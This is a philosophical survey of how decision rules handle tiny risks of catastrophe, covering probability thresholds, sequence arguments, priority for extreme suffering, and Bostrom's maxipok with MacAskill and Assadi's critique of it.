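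A fixed threshold can eliminate every outcome. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, ten of them poisonous and the rest painkillers, from which someone picks at random for a friend with a headache. If each pill counts as a separate outcome and the threshold is 1 in 5 million, all 10 million outcomes fall below it and nothing remains to calculate. Lee-Stronach therefore compares probabilities with one another:

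1. Find the most probable outcome of each option.
2. Ignore any outcome whose probability, divided by that of the most probable one, is below the threshold.
3. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Apply the lexical rule to the outcomes that remain.

The rule never ignores the most probable outcome, so the calculation always has an answer. In the pile, every pill is equally likely, so the rule ignores none of them.

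Lee-Stronach's threshold varies with the stakes, the quality of the information, and how much time and skill the decision-makers have. The right threshold is the one that gives the best expected results, as ranked by the lexical order, when people follow it as a rule. Officials who investigated every conspiracy theory would make slower and worse decisions about safety, so Lee-Stronach thinks morality requires them to ignore remote possibilities.

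This is a sensible account of limited attention, but it weakens the absolute priority of safety less than it seems to, because safety still comes first when we choose the threshold. Ignoring the 0.1% chance lowers the official's true expected safety from −0.9 to −1, so the threshold is justified only if it improves safety by more than that in other decisions. A planner with unlimited time would have no reason to ignore any chance of extinction.

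### How the division of outcomes changes the answer

Suppose the relative threshold is 1 in 100,000, so the rule ignores any outcome less than 1/100,000 as likely as the most probable one. Option B has a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and is otherwise harmless. The rule ignores the extinction, so B has no expected deaths and ranks above A, which has 10,000. But if we divide B's harmless outcome into 20 equally likely outcomes that differ only in the weather, each has a probability of about 5%. Extinction is now 1/50,000 as likely as the most probable outcome, so the rule counts it and B ranks below A.

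Barrington shows that we can't solve the problem by choosing the correct description of each situation. Suppose two commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning, and they may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctioned, it would hit a building with 100 civilians in it. Doris's would hit either a building with 99 or one with 101, with a 0.2% chance of each. Boris must count the malfunction, while Doris may ignore both of hers. Their situations do differ, because Doris's missile could hit either of two buildings, but that difference obviously shouldn't matter.

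One reply is to lower the threshold when there are more outcomes. A third commander, Morris, has a missile with slightly less than a 0.3% chance of malfunctioning, so he may test it. Suppose a successful test also wins him one of 1,000 prizes. Each prize has a probability of about 0.1%, so any threshold low enough to include the prizes also includes the malfunction. With the prizes on offer, Morris may no longer run the test.

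Grouping outcomes that are equally bad doesn't help either. It would combine the ten poisonous pills into a single outcome with a probability of 1 in a million, which is above Smith's threshold. But if the first pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on, the ten outcomes are not equally bad, so each stays separate and falls below the threshold. The friend may then take a pill from the deadlier pile but not from the original one.

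### Smith's two kinds of risk

Smith blames these results on using probability both to weight outcomes and to decide which ones to ignore. Probabilities are good weights for calculating expectations because they can be divided over shorter periods. If someone has an 80% chance of catching a disease during an hour in a quarantine ward, the chance for an average second is about 1 in 4,500. The same property makes probabilities a poor test of what to ignore, since a person could dismiss the risk in each of the 3,600 seconds and conclude that they won't catch the disease.

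He therefore adds a second measure of risk, which he calls *normic*. It ranks outcomes by how abnormal they would be, meaning how much explanation they would need. Normal outcomes have rank 0, and more abnormal ones have ranks 1, 2 and so on. An outcome that could happen in several ways is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them, so when an outcome is divided into parts, at least one part keeps the original rank. Catching the disease in a particular second needs no more explanation than catching it during the hour, so nobody may ignore it.

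The full rule works as follows:

1. Rank each outcome by how abnormal it would be, given the act and the evidence.
2. Ignore outcomes above a chosen rank, and scale up the probabilities of the rest.
3. Apply the lexical rule, using those probabilities.

A fatal crash on a short drive would need a special explanation, such as the driver fainting or someone tampering with the brakes. The driver may therefore ignore that risk and fetch the painkillers. Picking a poisonous pill at random needs no special explanation, because no pill is a more surprising choice than any other. The friend therefore may not ignore the risk of poison and must put up with the headache, even if only one pill in a billion is poisonous.

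This also gives Smith a reply to the earlier defence of continuity, that people who refuse to risk death for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. He argues that the two risks differ in kind, because death is a normal result of a gamble that has death as one of its outcomes but an abnormal result of crossing a street.

Finer division can still change the verdict under Smith's rule, but he proves that it always stops making a difference beyond some point. His rule also permits, but does not require, people to ignore abnormal outcomes.

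Whether option B is better or worse than A depends on what would cause the extinction. If a machine draws a number from 1 to 1 million and one number triggers the disaster, the outcome is normal and B is worse. If the disaster would need several reliable safety systems to fail at once for no known reason, we may ignore it, and B is better. The probability and the number of deaths are the same in both cases. It is hard to see why the difference in cause should decide whether 8 billion lives count, though people may well feel differently about the two cases. Extinction would also be unprecedented, so many of the ways it could happen would need a great deal of explanation. A rule that lets people ignore those would remove much of the protection that absolute priority was meant to give.

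Smith also admits that an outcome can be abnormal and still quite probable, so his rule could let people ignore a likely disaster. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high but leaves a full answer for later.

### What people lose by ignoring an outcome

Even with a perfect way to divide outcomes, ignoring an outcome means ignoring how likely it is and how bad it would be. Barrington imagines a clinician who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000. A normal vaccine dose has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Adding a chemical turns the dose pink and raises that chance to 1 in 1 million. Both risks are below the threshold, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the normal dose.

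The clinician could move the threshold to 1 in 50 million, between the two risks. But if a blue dose with a risk of 1 in a billion becomes available, the clinician must lower the threshold again to prefer it to the normal dose. The normal dose then becomes worse than no vaccine, although nothing about either option has changed.

Ignoring a possibility also distorts other choices that depend on it. One of Barrington's characters has promised not to play the trumpet while a housemate is at home, and the housemate is home on one random night a year. If chances below 1 in 350 may be ignored, the character may ignore this one and play. A rich friend then offers a bet that pays the character $1 billion if the housemate is home and loses the character one cent if not. Someone who treats the chance as zero will refuse. Similarly, someone who ignored B's chance of extinction would not pay a cent for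 a device that prevented it.

Separate thresholds for playing and betting would solve this unless the friend combined the two choices. Suppose that playing a gold trumpet means accepting the bet, and playing a silver one means declining it. Playing gold is clearly better than playing silver. But if the player ignores the chance that the housemate is home, the bet looks like a waste of a cent, and if they count that chance, they may not play at all.

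A threshold can even favour an option that is worse in one state of the world and better in none. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and a power station could develop either of two faults, each with a probability of 8 in a million. Under plan Y, either fault would kill one person. Plan X is identical except that the first fault would kill everyone.

- Plan Y: a 16 in a million chance of one death, which counts
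- Plan X: an 8 in a million chance of extinction and an 8 in a million chance of one death, neither of which counts

The rule therefore prefers X. Listing Y's two faults separately produces a tie, which is hardly better.

Some philosophers would add a *dominance principle*, under which an option is always preferred if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. That corrects the choice between X and Y. Barrington replies with an example of two brain implants for severe depression. Each cures about half of patients, depending on their genes, and each has a 0.2% chance of paralysing the patient. If that happens, the second implant still cures the depression and the first does not. A surgeon should therefore choose the second. But the first is better for patients with the right genes, so neither dominates, and a surgeon who ignores the 0.2% chance will be indifferent between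 them.

### Barrington's filtered maximisation

Barrington's own proposal ignores no outcomes. It removes options instead. Each outcome gets a *duty value*, which measures only how badly it violates an absolute duty. The decision-maker then proceeds in two stages:

1. Calculate each option's expected duty value, and discard any option that falls below a limit.
2. Choose the remaining option with the highest ordinary expected value, which counts violations along with everything else.

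If some duties rank above others, the first stage repeats for each level. Every new filter keeps the duties from the levels above, so higher duties always have more influence.

Barrington sets out five conditions that a theory of this kind should meet and illustrates them with Gary, who must drive to work. In the example, killing one person scores −10 million and the limit is −1,000, so Gary may take at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone.

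| Condition | Gary's car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit justifies a large risk | Unsafe, with a risk above 1 in 10,000 | Discarded |
| Benefits can justify a small risk | Safe, with a risk of 1 in 1 million | Scores −10 and survives |
| Worse violations count for more | Equally safe, but a crash would launch the world's nuclear weapons | Scores −80 billion and is discarded |
| Likelier violations count for more | Self-driving, with a risk of 1 in 10 billion | Survives and is better than the safe car |
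| Higher duties take precedence | Captures carbon, which saves one extra life but costs $1 | Survives and is better than the safe car |

The rival theories each fail at least one condition. Lee-Stronach's threshold fails the fourth, because Gary would ignore the risks of both the safe car and the self-driving car. Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach instead put a ceiling on the total value of lesser goods, so that they can never outweigh a large enough risk of killing. Barrington argues that this approach fails the fifth condition. Suppose the ceiling for saving lives is 5 million, the first life is worth 1 million and a dollar is worth 1. If Gary's work will save 5 million people whichever car he takes, the total is so close to the ceiling that one more life is worth less than a dollar.

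The car wired to the nuclear weapons is another version of option B, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people. On Gary's numbers, B therefore fails by an enormous margin, but so does A, whose expected duty value is −100 billion. If A and B are the only options, the filter discards both, and Barrington leaves open what to do when every option fails.

We can avoid this by making extinction the only absolute harm. The filter is then the same as the cap on risk discussed earlier, and whether B passes depends on the limit we choose.

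The filter fixes the problem with low probabilities. If B passes the filter and engineers halve its risk, its expected deaths fall to 4,000, and the second stage counts the whole improvement, which a rule that ignored B's risk would miss. But the filter lacks one advantage of the lexical rule, which didn't require anyone to estimate how bad extinction is. In the second stage, the ranking of A and B again depends on the penalty for the lost future.

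### The costs of filtering

Barrington acknowledges that filtering, like any cap, violates independence, but argues that absolutists should accept this. Outcomes that two options share can push one of them over the limit, so it makes sense for those outcomes to affect the choice.

A harder case involves a gun with 100 chambers, one of them loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If the first chamber is empty, nobody else is in danger, and pulling the trigger only frightens her. An absolutist who knew the chamber was loaded would not pull the trigger, because no benefit justifies a certain killing, and one who knew it was empty would have no reason to. But if they don't know, and the filter allows a 1% chance of killing someone, they should pull it because it might save the others.

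Ignoring small probabilities produced the same fault in the power station example, but Barrington has a better defence here. Suppose the other people would die if chamber 67 was loaded instead. Pulling the trigger would still have the same chances of killing Amber and of saving them, so it seems reasonable to pull. It would be strange if the choice depended on which chamber put the others in danger. Someone who doesn't know which chamber is loaded also lacks the knowledge that would make pulling the trigger absolutely wrong. Still, this person would always regret the choice on learning which chamber was loaded.

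Someone can get around the filter by choosing at random, as with the factory's cap on risk, and Barrington finds this much harder to defend. If 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, the filter forbids pulling the trigger. But someone could toss seven coins and pull it only if they all land heads. The chance of killing Amber is then 0.77%, which is within a 1% limit. Similarly, the filter would let a government toss six coins and, if they all landed heads, run an experiment with a 50% chance of ending the world.

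### When small risks add up

Filtering also leaves the agglomeration problem unsolved. If the limit on extinction risk is 1 in 100,000, eleven projects as risky as B would each pass the filter on their own, but at most ten could pass as a set.

If regulators ignore every risk below some threshold, the ignored risks can add up to a large one without anyone noticing. Suppose 100,000 independent projects each carry a 9 in a million chance of causing extinction. Each is below a threshold of 1 in 100,000, but together they have a 59% chance of causing extinction. A regulator can avoid this by judging all the projects as a single policy, but must then reject some that would be acceptable individually and needs a way to choose which.

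Smith's rule removes the conflict between the separate and joint verdicts, but it has a serious drawback. A combined outcome is only as abnormal as its least abnormal part, so if extinction would be abnormal enough to ignore under each project, it is abnormal enough to ignore under all 100,000, even with a probability of 59%. Smith finds this kind of probable but abnormal disaster troubling. The stricter threshold he suggests might stop the projects together, but it would also stop each one separately if their outcomes are equally abnormal.

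Huemer proposes abandoning absolute priority. If an act that is sure to involve a violation has a finite weight W against it, then an act with probability p of a violation has weight p × W against it. Two acts that each carry a 0.9% risk then count almost exactly twice as much as one, and 1% is no longer a threshold. W can be very large, so that only extreme benefits outweigh a serious risk. But some benefit will always be large enough, which is what supporters of absolute priority wanted to rule out.

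## Where to draw the line between catastrophe and lesser harm

Anyone who keeps absolute priority must also decide which harms receive it. Most harms come in degrees, so the harm threshold has to fall between two outcomes that are almost the same. Stefánsson argues that the lexical rule then has at least one of three faults:

- If the threshold is sharp, a trivial difference in harm determines whether any benefit could justify a risk.
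- If the threshold is vague, the rule may permit choices that run in a circle.
- If a vague threshold doesn't permit a circle, it leads to paralysis, because the rule sometimes forbids every available option.

### One more patient in intensive care

Stefánsson imagines a government deciding early in the Covid-19 pandemic whether to lock down the economy. Suppose it treats 5,000 patients needing intensive care as a catastrophe. Its economic advisers agree on how much the country would gain by staying open, and its health experts agree that at most 4,999 patients would then need intensive care. The government is about to decide that the gain is worth it when a fringe expert predicts 5,000. Everyone considers this person the least reliable of the experts, but there is some chance that the prediction is right.

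If the government puts that chance at one in a billion, the catastrophe score of staying open falls from 0 to −0.000000001. No economic gain can then justify staying open, assuming that a lockdown carries no such risk. The government must therefore refuse any chance of one more patient, although it was willing to risk 4,999 for money.

A defender could answer that the extra patient matters because that patient makes the difference between a catastrophe and a lesser harm. But the defender must then explain what is special about 5,000. The best explanation is hospital capacity. If intensive care units can treat 4,999 people, the next patient forces doctors to choose whom to leave untreated. Stefánsson replies that only one person would go without care, and each of the 5,000 would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that person. This would be tragic, but it hardly explains why no benefit could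 justify the risk.

A threshold of one death would be less arbitrary, and Steel and Bartha suggest in passing that each patient's death might count as a catastrophe. Stefánsson finds this more plausible than any higher number, though not from the point of view of a whole society. A government that adopted it could hardly allow road traffic, because it could never accept a higher risk of even one death for an economic gain.

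It doesn't help to let the badness of each extra patient grow until the total becomes infinite at 5,000, because some benefit would still justify a gamble that might lead to 4,999 patients, but none would justify one that might lead to 5,000.

### Why a vague threshold leads to a circle

The natural response is that "catastrophe" is vague, as "bald" is. Suppose that 4,000 patients are clearly not a catastrophe, 6,000 clearly are, and the numbers in between are unclear. Stefánsson's argument then runs as follows:

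1. Policy 0 leads to 4,000 patients.
2. Policy 1 leads to 4,001 patients and a larger economic gain. One more patient can't turn a lesser harm into a catastrophe, so policy 1 is better than policy 0 if the extra gain is large enough.
3. Policy 2 adds another patient and a further gain, so it is better than policy 1. The same reasoning applies at every step up to policy 2,000.
4. Policy 2,000 leads to 6,000 patients, which is clearly a catastrophe. No economic gain can make up for that, so policy 0 is better than policy 2,000.

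A government that follows the rule can therefore move from policy 0 to policy 2,000 one step at a time and then back to policy 0. If each change costs money, it ends up with the same policy and less money. This is awkward for Bartha and DesRoches, who proposed the lexical rule partly to show that a precautionary principle could be consistent.

A defender can try to break the circle by saying that somewhere in the middle it becomes indeterminate whether the next policy is better. Stefánsson asks what the government should do at that point. If it may choose either policy, it can still go round the circle. If it is also indeterminate what the government may choose, the same question comes up again. If it may choose neither policy and has no other option, it cannot act permissibly.

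Stefánsson acknowledges that these examples need unrealistically exact predictions. Real forecasts give a range. Suppose there is a 2% chance of at least 5,000 patients with a lockdown and a 3% chance without one. Moving the threshold to 5,001 would change both figures slightly, and the rule would probably still favor the lockdown, so the exact position of the line would matter much less. But a trivial difference in probability can still determine the choice, because the rule would also require a lockdown if the figures were 2% and 2.0001%.

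### The Large Hadron Collider

Stefánsson's other version of the argument concerns probability. In 2008 critics tried to stop CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from starting its Large Hadron Collider because they feared it might create a black hole and end humanity. One of the most vocal was the German biochemist Otto Rössler. The critics filed lawsuits, including one at the European Court of Human Rights, but the courts dismissed them. CERN's safety review concluded there was no danger, since nature had already produced similar collisions many times.

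Stefánsson agrees that CERN was right to go ahead but doubts that anyone could be 100% certain that Rössler was wrong. If Rössler's argument deserved any weight, the lexical rule would have required CERN to cancel the experiment.

Suppose CERN instead ignores risks below a de minimis threshold of 1 in a billion, and Rössler's argument leaves CERN's estimate of the risk at 0.99 in a billion, so the experiment can go ahead. Then another professor reaches the same conclusion as Rössler, and the estimate rises to 1.01 in a billion. CERN must now cancel, however valuable the experiment would be. It ignored a risk of nearly 8 expected deaths, but an increase of 0.16 changes its decision. Stefánsson points out that Lee-Stronach's relative threshold and Smith's ranking by abnormality have the same problem, because they are also precise.

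A vague probability threshold leads back to circular preferences. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a higher GDP in return for a tiny chance of extinction, and then repeatedly offering a little more of both. Suppose each offer adds $1,000 to GDP and one in a trillion to the chance of extinction. The chance is at first small enough to ignore, and no single step seems to make it too large, so each offer looks better than the last. But after a billion offers, GDP is $1 trillion higher, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, and the government would rather have refused the first offer.

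Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this. Each offer causes 0.008 expected deaths, which cost $64,000 at the $8 million per death mentioned earlier, so the government should refuse even the first $1,000 offer. But if each offer were worth $100,000, the government should accept all billion of them, which supporters of absolute priority find unacceptable.

Stefánsson considers the probability version less troubling than the lockdown, and suspects that supporters of the lexical rule would accept it. They could object that every option carries some chance of extinction, but the rule would still select whichever option had the lower chance.

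### The general argument from sequences

The lockdown example resembles what philosophers call a *sequence argument* or *spectrum argument*. For pain, the argument has three premises:

1. A finite number of small steps leads from torture to a mild ache.
2. However many people suffer at one level of pain, some larger number suffering at the next level down would be worse.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.

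It follows that enough mild aches are worse than torture. If there are 100 levels and each step down requires ten times as many people, 10⁹⁹ people having a mild ache is worse than one person being tortured. A similar sequence leads from extinction through injuries to sprained ankles.

Some philosophers think such arguments are a reason to reject transitivity. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, try to keep it by appealing to vagueness or to the idea that some outcomes have no common measure. Anyone who keeps transitivity and accepts that the steps are small, but denies the conclusion, must reject premise 2.

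Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, show that there are two ways for one thing to be beyond the reach of another. They discuss goods, but the results are the same for harms:

- *Strong superiority.* A single harm of one kind is worse than any number of harms of another kind.
- *Weak superiority.* Some number of harms of one kind is worse than any number of harms of another kind.

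Many people assume that if torture is strongly superior to a mild ache, there must be a step somewhere at which one level of pain is strongly superior to the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that this is false and give an example with three values, 5, 3 and 2. Each further item of the same kind adds half as much as the one before. Applied to harms, this gives:

| Harm | One | Two | Limit for any number |
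|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One X is worse than any number of Zs, because 5 is greater than 4. But three Ys are worse than one X, and three Zs are worse than one Y, so neither step involves strong superiority.

Both steps involve weak superiority. Two Xs are worse than any number of Ys, and two Ys are worse than any number of Zs. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if every pair of harms is comparable and "worse than" is transitive, weak superiority between the ends of a sequence means there is also weak superiority between two neighbours in it, however similar those neighbours are. They say we can either deny that any harm is superior to another in either sense, or accept that superiority doesn't always mark a large difference.

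The example works only because each further harm of the same kind adds less. After ten Ys, an eleventh adds about 0.003, while the first Z could add 2, even though Z is the milder harm. This violates a condition that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call independence, under which replacing one part of a combination with something worse always makes the whole worse. Their condition concerns combined harms, unlike the axiom about gambles.

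If we keep the condition, weak superiority becomes strong superiority, and there must be a sharp jump somewhere in the sequence. Supporters of absolute priority must therefore either let the billionth victim count for almost nothing, which is the reverse of catastrophe aversion, or count every victim equally and accept the jump.

### Hypersensitivity

In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer objects that such a jump makes a view *hypersensitive*, meaning that a slight difference in one respect makes a radical difference in another. A view would be hypersensitive, for example, if it implied that someone deserved hell instead of heaven because of one extra mild swear word.

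Many ordinary cut-offs are not like this. Someone a day short of 18 can't vote, but only because the law makes that day matter. A feather can tip a balanced scale and knock over a row of dominoes, but the feather has then caused a large difference. Similarly, giving great weight to the 5,000th patient would not be puzzling if that patient's arrival made the whole hospital system fail. The government would then be trying to prevent the resulting deaths, and it would still need to say how many of them amount to a catastrophe.

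Rejecting premise 2 leads to hypersensitivity even if we change one person's pain at a time. If some number of people in severe pain is worse than any number in slightly milder pain, then at some point easing one person's pain by one small step must outweigh any number of additional people suffering at the milder level. Pummer finds this deeply puzzling because the benefit to that one person can be as small as we like.

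A common reply is that sequence arguments are only versions of the heap puzzle. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Vagueness is a fairly satisfactory answer for heaps, because in a borderline case "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of the same sand. But Pummer argues that "better" and "not better" are different ways for things to be, so one of them must be true even if it is unsettled which.

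Vagueness about where a jump occurs also does not make the jump smaller. Pummer gives the analogy of a theory on which 100 possible worlds are exactly alike in every natural respect, but 99 are very good and one is not good at all. Adding that it is indeterminate which world is the exception does not make the theory easier to believe. This strengthens Stefánsson's case, because a vague harm threshold would then be implausible even if it never led to a circle or to paralysis.

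### Whether extinction is all or nothing

The lockdown version of the problem may not arise for extinction, since a species either has living members or has none. Stefánsson grants that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, but also mentions the objection that extinction may matter only because it reduces the number of people who ever live, and that number is a matter of degree.

Suppose one disaster kills everyone at once, and another leaves 10,000 survivors whose descendants die out after 300 years. If what matters is how many people ever live, the two are almost equally bad. A threshold that put only the immediate extinction in the top tier would be as arbitrary as one that separated 4,999 patients from 5,000.

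Timing raises the same difficulty, because a rule against extinction has to apply only to premature extinction. If extinction tomorrow is a catastrophe and extinction in a billion years is not, some date must separate the two. Delaying extinction by one day, from just before that date to just after it, would then change a risk that no benefit could justify into one that some benefit could.

A defender can reply that humanity's existence is valuable in itself, whatever the number of people. Humanity either exists at a given moment or doesn't, but how long it lasts is a matter of degree. The broader idea of existential catastrophe is more clearly a matter of degree, because it includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and losses can be more or less drastic.

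If extinction is the only catastrophe, the ranking of options A and B can depend on a small number of survivors. Suppose B's disaster spared 10,000 people who were certain to rebuild. B would then have a catastrophe score of 0 and slightly fewer than 8,000 expected deaths, so it would be better than A. If the disaster spared nobody, B would be worse than A, as before.

In reality, survivors' chances of recovering would probably improve gradually with their numbers. If 10,000 survivors had a 50% chance of recovering, B would carry a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction and would again be worse than A. Uncertainty therefore turns a sudden change in severity into a gradual change in probability. That makes the line look less arbitrary, but the collider problem remains because a lexical rule still gives priority to any chance of extinction, however small.

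### Giving priority to extreme suffering

Some people reserve the top tier for extreme suffering instead of extinction. They hold that no amount of mild discomfort could be as bad as torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes one such view, which sets the threshold at suffering so intense that the person cannot consent to it. The Center also warns against describing a harm only by its cause. Long exposure to 50°C may begin as discomfort and become agony, so it is not an example of prolonged mild pain.

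A stronger view is that no amount of happiness for other people can make up for extreme suffering either. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives this from two premises that many people find plausible:

- *Torture and slightly bad lives.* Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- *Good lives and bad lives.* However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough bad lives as well makes the overall change bad, even if those lives are only just not worth living.

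The derivation also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that betterness is transitive, and that people unaffected by a change make no difference to whether it is good. It then works like this:

1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad lives. Ten tortured lives would then be no worse than 10,000 slightly bad lives, and so on for any number. This contradicts the premise about torture, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
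2. Take any number of good lives. Some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them.
3. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

Mogensen presents this as a puzzle and does not endorse the conclusion. A series of small steps connects a tortured life to a slightly bad one, so the premise about torture is vulnerable to a sequence argument. Anyone who uses this derivation can't reply that additional bad lives count for less, because the assumption about unaffected people rules that out.

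Supporters sometimes appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Some citizens walk away when they learn of it, and many readers sympathise. Mogensen thinks those readers are objecting to how the city uses the child. He considers a case where the child lives in a distant country, and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the suffering but would be lost in the effort to end it. He then no longer finds it obvious that the city should give up its happiness to help the child.

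### Outcomes worse than extinction

Mogensen thinks the biggest drawback of giving extreme suffering this priority is that it makes extinction appear desirable, because a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives, and under such a rule no number of happy lives could make up for them.

This can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose both disasters would be painless, humanity's future would contain a billion cases of extreme suffering, and A would leave that future unchanged. B has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, so it prevents 1,000 of those cases in expectation. A prevents none, so B is better. But if people would eventually prevent more extreme suffering than they cause, for example by helping wild animals, B is worse. The ranking therefore depends on a forecast about the distant future, not on the number of deaths.

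Mogensen describes two ways to resist the conclusion about extinction. Supporters can set the threshold at a level of suffering so terrible that nobody can be sure such a life will ever occur. This helps only if they also adopt a further rule about uncertainty, because a lexical rule would still count the slightest chance of such a life. They can also point out that a ranking of populations does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do, and that there may be separate reasons to preserve humanity.

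### Answers to the sequence argument

Defenders of the priority of extreme suffering have answered the sequence argument in several ways. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, begins with a jump in badness that most people already accept, which is that no number of perfectly neutral experiences is as bad as one slightly unpleasant experience, although the two kinds may feel almost alike. Justin Klocksiem defends a similar line between discomfort and genuine pain. On this view, genuine pain adds a new dimension of badness, which starts at zero and increases gradually.

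The comparison is less helpful than it looks because discomforts, unlike neutral experiences, have badness that can be added up. If the slightest genuine pain is worse than any amount of the most severe discomfort, the view is still hypersensitive.

*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) uses Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's result to avoid strong superiority between neighbours. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one or two seconds are not. In the sequence from a stubbed toe to one, two and three seconds of torment, enough of each harm can then outweigh the next. This answers the claim that there must be a strong jump between neighbours. But the third second of torment, like the 5,000th patient, still turns a harm that enough stubbed toes could outweigh into one that no number could.

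Another answer, which Vinding prefers and the philosopher Simon Knutsson has developed, is that a comparison can be true to a degree. Suppose there are 100 steps from unbearable suffering to mild discomfort. It might be true to degree 0.01 that suffering at each level is worse than any amount at the next level down. If these degrees add up, it is completely true that unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, but there is no sharp break between them.

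Degrees of truth describe our uncertainty about similar pains better than a sharp line does. But they don't determine which patients a hospital should treat when the claim is true to degree 0.4, and any answer has to avoid the circle and the paralysis that Stefánsson describes.

Critics also suspect that these views come from a failure of imagination, since nobody can picture trillions of mild aches. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, responds that people may neglect intensity as well as number. Someone who is comfortable may be just as unable to imagine agony. Both points are fair, and they weaken the intuitions on both sides without showing which side is closer to the truth.

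### How such views guide choices

Critics such as Huemer object that these views would force us to spend everything on a narrow set of causes. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, replies that ranking extreme suffering above mild suffering doesn't mean ranking it above premature death or rights violations. Even someone who cared only about extreme suffering would need science, competent government and international cooperation to reduce it. And if society put vast resources into the best cause, other causes would soon offer more for each extra dollar.

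Mild suffering also remains relevant because we often can't tell how badly someone is suffering. Severe depression may not be visible, and a patient who wakes during surgery may look unconscious. Vinding therefore recommends comparing expected amounts of extreme suffering. In one example, we can help either of two groups:

| Group | Number | Chance that they can suffer extremely | Expected number who can |
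|---|---|---|---|
| Small animals | 1 billion | 10% | 100 million |
| Larger animals | 1 million | 51% | 510,000 |

Helping the small animals is about 196 times as valuable by this measure, although they probably can't suffer extremely. Someone who rounded 10% down to zero and 51% up to certainty would help the larger ones instead. Vinding adds that such estimates may be unreliable and that people should use other rules of thumb alongside them.

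Whether the threshold is sharp or gradual matters much less on this approach, because nobody knows exactly which beings are above it. But mild suffering then counts mainly as a sign or cause of something worse, so the problem of risk described earlier remains.

Vinding also describes a position that doesn't require absolute priority in theory. If badness rises much faster than intensity, one case of the worst suffering could be worse than all the mild suffering that could ever physically occur. Someone who believes this can accept every step of the sequence argument, including the conclusion that 10⁹⁹ mild aches are worse than torture. The observable universe contains far fewer than 10⁹⁹ atoms, so nobody will ever face this choice.

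## Near-absolute priority from very large finite stakes

If extinction is bad enough, it can take priority over nearly everything in the same way, without a lexical rule or an infinite value. In Option B, we have mostly counted the 8 billion people alive today. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) also counts the people who would otherwise have lived later. In the scenario he calls conservative, a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives, or 10 million billion.

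B's expected loss is then 0.000001 × 10¹⁶ = 10 billion lives. A's is still 10,000, provided humanity recovers, so B is a million times as bad. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives and several others, most of them from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The last column shows how small B's chance of extinction must be for the two options to be equally bad.

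| What the estimate assumes | Future lives | Chance at which B is as bad as A |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 0 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 10 billion people on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Bostrom's scenario | 10¹⁶ | 1 in a trillion |
| Humanity settles the solar system | 10²⁷ | 1 in 10²³ |
| Humanity settles the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 1 in 10³² |

With the last figure, a change of 1 in 10²⁶ in the probability of extinction outweighs the lives of everyone alive today. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so in practice this rule ranks options by their chance of extinction, much as a lexical rule does. It still satisfies the continuity axiom in principle, because a large enough benefit would justify any risk.

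### The maxipok rule

In an earlier paper, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*, Bostrom wrote that for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. In 2013 he recommended a rule called *maxipok*, under which people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

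MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give a formula that shows when this rule works. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, let K be the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and let a catastrophe be worth 0. An action that changes P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁ then improves expected value by:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if humanity survives. Under maxipok, only the first term counts. If K₀ is 10¹⁶ lives, saving a million people today is worth as much as raising P by 1 in 10 billion, so ignoring the million rarely changes the decision. The argument works with a finite K₀ as long as it is very large.

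However, a large K₀ also magnifies any lasting change in the quality of the future. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could soon build weapons able to kill everyone. A world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0, but it would also make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. With K₀ at 100, the formula gives:

- Gain from survival: 0.01 × 100 = 1
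- Loss of quality: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, although that choice makes the expected future 4 units worse. In Bostrom's scenario, this is equivalent to losing 400 trillion lives.

### Whether futures are either near-best or near-worthless

MacAskill and Assadi conclude that maxipok needs a further assumption, which they call *Dichotomy*. Under this assumption, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can produce a future in between. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy and reject them all.

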